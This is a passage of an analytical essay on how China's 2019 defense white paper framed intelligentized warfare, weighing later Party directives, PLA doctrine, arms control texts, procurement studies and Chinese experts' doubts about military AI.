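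The language of intelligentized warfare passes part of the same test. PLA authors had been using it in Chinese since about 2017, and Dahm found that authoritative commentaries on it and related subjects became more frequent in the official military press after the white paper came out. This shows only that the PLA took the idea seriously. Wuthnow and Fravel looked for a corresponding change in the guideline and did not find one.

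### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a mention in a white paper shows settled policy. Yatsuzuka treats it as evidence of a consensus to prepare, while McReynolds holds that nothing in such a paper is an instruction to the PLA. The way officials vet the papers supports a position between the two. The clause very likely reflects a judgment that the leadership accepts, but it cannot show that the CMC had decided how the PLA should fight an intelligentized war, or even that it had begun to plan for one.

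Analysts also differ on whether "first signs" means that intelligentized warfare has begun or that it is still far off. Yatsuzuka sees its beginnings in drone flights near Japan. Kania writes about it mostly in the future tense, and Dahm reports that some Chinese authors treat intelligentization as a separate stage to which the PLA should aspire. The Chinese idiom suggests a beginning more than a distant prospect. He Lei, a prominent PLA writer, took a similar view in August 2019, two weeks after the white paper, in a *People's Liberation Army Daily* article titled "Intelligentized wars are not far off", though the title still places such wars in the future. The two views are compatible if the "first signs" are new weapons and experiments, and a war in which they play the central part has yet to happen.

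The last disagreement is over the admitted lag. Cordesman read it as part of a reassuring self-portrait, while Kania thought the PLA was "clear-eyed" about its shortcomings and saw the fear of falling behind as a spur to innovation. The Chinese-language evidence for Kania's reading is fairly strong. Fravel found scholars of the Academy of Military Science admitting that the army was still working through mechanization and informationization and had many "shortcomings". The military authors whom Dahm read agreed that China was well behind the United States in military AI, a comparison the white paper did not make. These authors were writing for other Chinese officers, so they can hardly have been trying to calm the neighbors. They did have another reason to stress the gap, because an army that believes it is behind can more easily ask for money and reform.

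## What has happened since 2019

As of November 2025, China had not published a successor to the 2019 paper, which makes this the longest gap in the series. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) gives the number of national defense white papers as ten, the same total the defense ministry had reached with the July 2019 paper. That count excludes the paper on national security that the office issued in May 2025. Evidence of whether the clause on intelligentized warfare led to anything therefore has to come from Party documents, PLA purchasing records and the work of Chinese military experts.

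### Intelligentization gets a deadline

In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee announced a new military goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. As part of that goal, it told the armed forces to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanization, informationization and intelligentization. In the 2019 white paper, published fifteen months earlier, that phrase had covered only the first two. The government repeated the order in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

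According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the CMC set the 2027 goal internally at an enlarged meeting in late 2019. If so, the white paper came out only months before the decision, and its drafters may have known where the discussion was heading. China has not published the goal's main requirements, but the Pentagon links it to three capabilities: winning a war over Taiwan, deterring or restraining the United States, and keeping other countries from joining in or taking advantage. These describe what the PLA must be able to do to its opponents, and a military could in principle have all three with very little AI.

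In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping told the PLA to "study and grasp the characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare" and called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. Unlike the 2019 paper, the report named the two forms of war side by side, as things the PLA had to understand. The order to study them suggests that the leadership did not think its officers understood them yet. According to congressional testimony by Stokes (2024), Xi asked in March 2023 for a larger share of combat forces "in new domains and of new qualities", a phrase that covers AI and other new technology.

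It is harder to establish whether any of this reached the military strategic guideline. The Department of Defense thinks the CMC probably began revising the guideline in late 2022, and describes the result as a renewed focus on trends the PLA had already identified, including intelligentization. It expects those changes to be minor. It also writes that the 2019 revision probably made "major changes" to the 2014 guideline, which contradicts Wuthnow and Fravel's finding that little changed except the name. The department does not say what those major changes were or how it knows about them. It may have intelligence that it cannot publish, so its judgment is a reason to keep the question open, but outsiders can check only Wuthnow and Fravel's finding.

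The PLA has rewritten much of its doctrine below the level of the strategic guideline. In November 2020 it issued a trial outline for joint operations, the first document in a new generation of doctrine to replace that of 1999. In 2021 its writers began to discuss "multi-domain precision warfare", which the Pentagon calls the PLA's core operational concept. In this concept, a shared network gathers information from every service, software uses AI and big data to find weak points in the American system of forces, and commanders then direct strikes at those points. AI has a specific role in speeding up the analysis, but the underlying idea is close to the "system-vs-system" combat of the 2015 white paper.

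The Pentagon reports that the PLA is "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for intelligentized warfare, more than six years after the 2019 white paper announced the first signs of it. CSET noted in a 2024 study that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war, and thought the definitions were deliberately vague.

The Party documents strongly support Yatsuzuka's view that the PLA had agreed to prepare for intelligentized warfare, at least in building the force. McReynolds was right that a white paper is not an order to the troops, but in this case orders followed. There is very little evidence that the CMC has also made intelligentized war the basic point, and the continuing work on theory and doctrine suggests that it has not.

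### Restraint for foreign readers

The government wrote about military AI quite differently in its arms control paper of 27 November 2025. In the opening survey of world affairs, the State Council Information Office groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as fields where military uses are developing quickly. It warns that these uses are upsetting the balance between offense and defense and creating new challenges for strategic stability, the conditions that keep nuclear powers from attacking one another. It adds that the "militarization trend in emerging fields is accelerating" and unsettling the ethics of war. The office also blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for the wider arms race.

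The arms control white paper proposes international rules as the remedy. According to *China releases white paper on arms control*, a China Daily report (Zhao, 2025), it calls for the United Nations to lead in creating a framework and standards for these fields, with every country taking part and developing countries having a larger say. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, notes that this was the first Chinese white paper of its kind with a whole chapter on governing such fields. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the paper as a bid to shape the rules early.

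China answered a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the military uses of AI with a submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. It asks all states, and major powers above all, not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage, which the 2019 white paper had accused the United States of doing. It also says that humans should always bear final responsibility and control the weapons systems concerned, and that military uses of AI should comply with international humanitarian law and keep civilian casualties down. This partly fills a gap in the 2019 paper, which contained no rule on autonomous weapons. But the submission doesn't specify how closely a human must supervise a weapon, so it would be hard to prove that any particular system broke the rule.

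These texts and the 2019 clause start from the same premise. In the submission, the government accepts that AI is already in wide military use and will change how wars are fought, much as it held in the white paper that a new form of war was appearing. But in 2019 it told its own forces to speed up, while in 2025 it asked all governments to be careful. A state can want both, since rules that slow a stronger rival help an army that is catching up. The texts on restraint are good evidence of China's diplomatic position but little evidence of what the PLA intends to build. Nothing in the Party's orders to the PLA suggests that these texts have slowed intelligentization.

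### What the PLA has been buying

Purchasing records partly show what the PLA wants from AI, because the PLA publicly advertises many of its smaller contracts to attract civilian firms. CSET researchers have collected these notices in three studies.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The difference is not good evidence of growth, because the later sample spans two years instead of one and uses a very broad definition. The study counted a notice if it might involve AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and labeling of data.

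The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, of which only 338 won two or more. Since nearly four in five suppliers won just once, the army seems to be trying out many products more than equipping its units with a chosen few. According to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*, suppliers outside the traditional defense industry won 764 of the contracts.

The largest of the three studies, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers an earlier step in the process, when the PLA asks companies for bids. It draws on more than 9,000 of these requests, also from 2023 and 2024, and closely examines many of those related to command, intelligence, communications and targeting. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software that would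 automatically match intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Others concerned tracking American ships and submarines, forecasting political unrest from news and social media, and producing or detecting deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people).

Most of the budgets were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of prototyping, in which the PLA expects many projects to fail and wants to learn quickly which ones do. They found no requests for major weapons systems, but the PLA would be unlikely to advertise those, and the data exclude classified purchases. Their records end before delivery, so they could not tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

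Other evidence suggests that some of this has moved from documents into practice. The Department of Defense reports that AI and unmanned systems appear increasingly often in PLA exercises and training, and that the PLA kept experimenting with AI throughout 2024. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that attention at the September 2025 Beijing parade centered on unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets. The parade showed that these machines exist, but spectators could not tell how much the combat aircraft decide without human input. The same uncertainty applies to the 2016 and 2017 drone flights that Yatsuzuka describes.

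In April 2024 the leadership dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units, after only eight years. Its space and cyber branches became separate forces directly under the CMC, alongside a new Information Support Force that runs the PLA's networks and communications. This weakens another of Yatsuzuka's arguments, that the Strategic Support Force was central to the PLA's preparations for intelligentized warfare. The work continues, so the change does not show that China lost interest in AI. But the only new organization, the Information Support Force, connects the rest of the military, a task that belongs to informationization, and the leadership evidently wanted to supervise that task directly.

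The evidence supports those who thought the shift had begun, if "begun" means sustained experimentation across the whole military. The purchasing records are strong evidence of this because the PLA wrote them for suppliers who had to deliver what it asked for. There is much less public evidence that AI already plays a central part in how Chinese units would fight. The Pentagon says China's leaders expect the real revolution when armed forces *fully* integrate AI. That puts it in the future, which is consistent with Kania's more cautious tense.

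### What Chinese experts doubt

The 2019 paper admitted backwardness but did not mention any weakness in AI. Chinese specialists have since been much more specific. For the 2024 study, CSET researcher Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and scholars wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote another 16.

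Many of the complaints are about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units cannot use it to train their systems. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades and has little combat data. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so software trained on them may behave differently in a war. Some authors proposed using methods that learn from small samples or working with commercial data-processing firms.

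They also worried about the networks. Drones produce more video than the PLA's data links can carry, jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Different parts of the military have developed equipment without common standards, which makes it hard to connect. These are failures of informationization, the stage that the 2019 paper called inadequate. That admission matters for AI because an algorithm that picks targets using images from a hundred sensors is of little use if the images arrive late or not at all.

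The authors also doubted the technology itself. They worried that commanders would not trust a recommendation the software could not explain, that an enemy could corrupt the training data or fool the system with altered inputs, and that an AI error might start or escalate a war. They also doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. American officials have similar concerns, so these doubts show less about China's position relative to the United States than the complaints about paper records and missing standards do.

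The study is a limited measure of the lag. It shows which problems Chinese experts write about, but not how serious the problems are, since many of the authors had no access to secret programs. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of present weakness. This is reasonable, but it may treat some routine advice as criticism. The articles stop at the end of 2022, before the PLA published any of the requests in the later study.

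Those requests relate to a weakness that PLA publications had long discussed, the poor judgment of some commanders. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived shortcomings in its officer corps. This confirms that the PLA's self-criticism, including slogans such as the "five incapables", has pushed it toward AI as well as better training. The solution is awkward because an officer who cannot judge a situation is also badly placed to notice when the software is wrong, and the experts in Bresnick's sample were already worried that users would rely on such systems too much.

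Xi's purge of senior officers has further disrupted the PLA's leadership. In October 2023 he removed the defense minister, Li Shangfu, probably over corruption in weapons buying, which Li had earlier overseen for the CMC. American officials do not think the purge has stopped the PLA's modernization. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, summed up the Pentagon's findings as "simultaneous disruption and progress". A general from the Defense Intelligence Agency told a House subcommittee much the same in April 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both accounts concern the PLA as a whole, not AI specifically.

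The evidence clearly favors Kania's reading of the admitted lag over Cordesman's. The weaknesses that the government conceded in 2019 were real enough that Chinese specialists discussed them in detail among themselves and added several that the white paper left out. Despite these weaknesses, most saw AI as a chance for the PLA to catch up with the United States or pass it, and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, had called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake at a turning point.

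The size of the gap today is less certain. According to the Department of Defense, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the American lead in language models during 2024, but China was still behind in the most advanced chips for AI. Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA was looking for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which supports the Department's judgment about chips.
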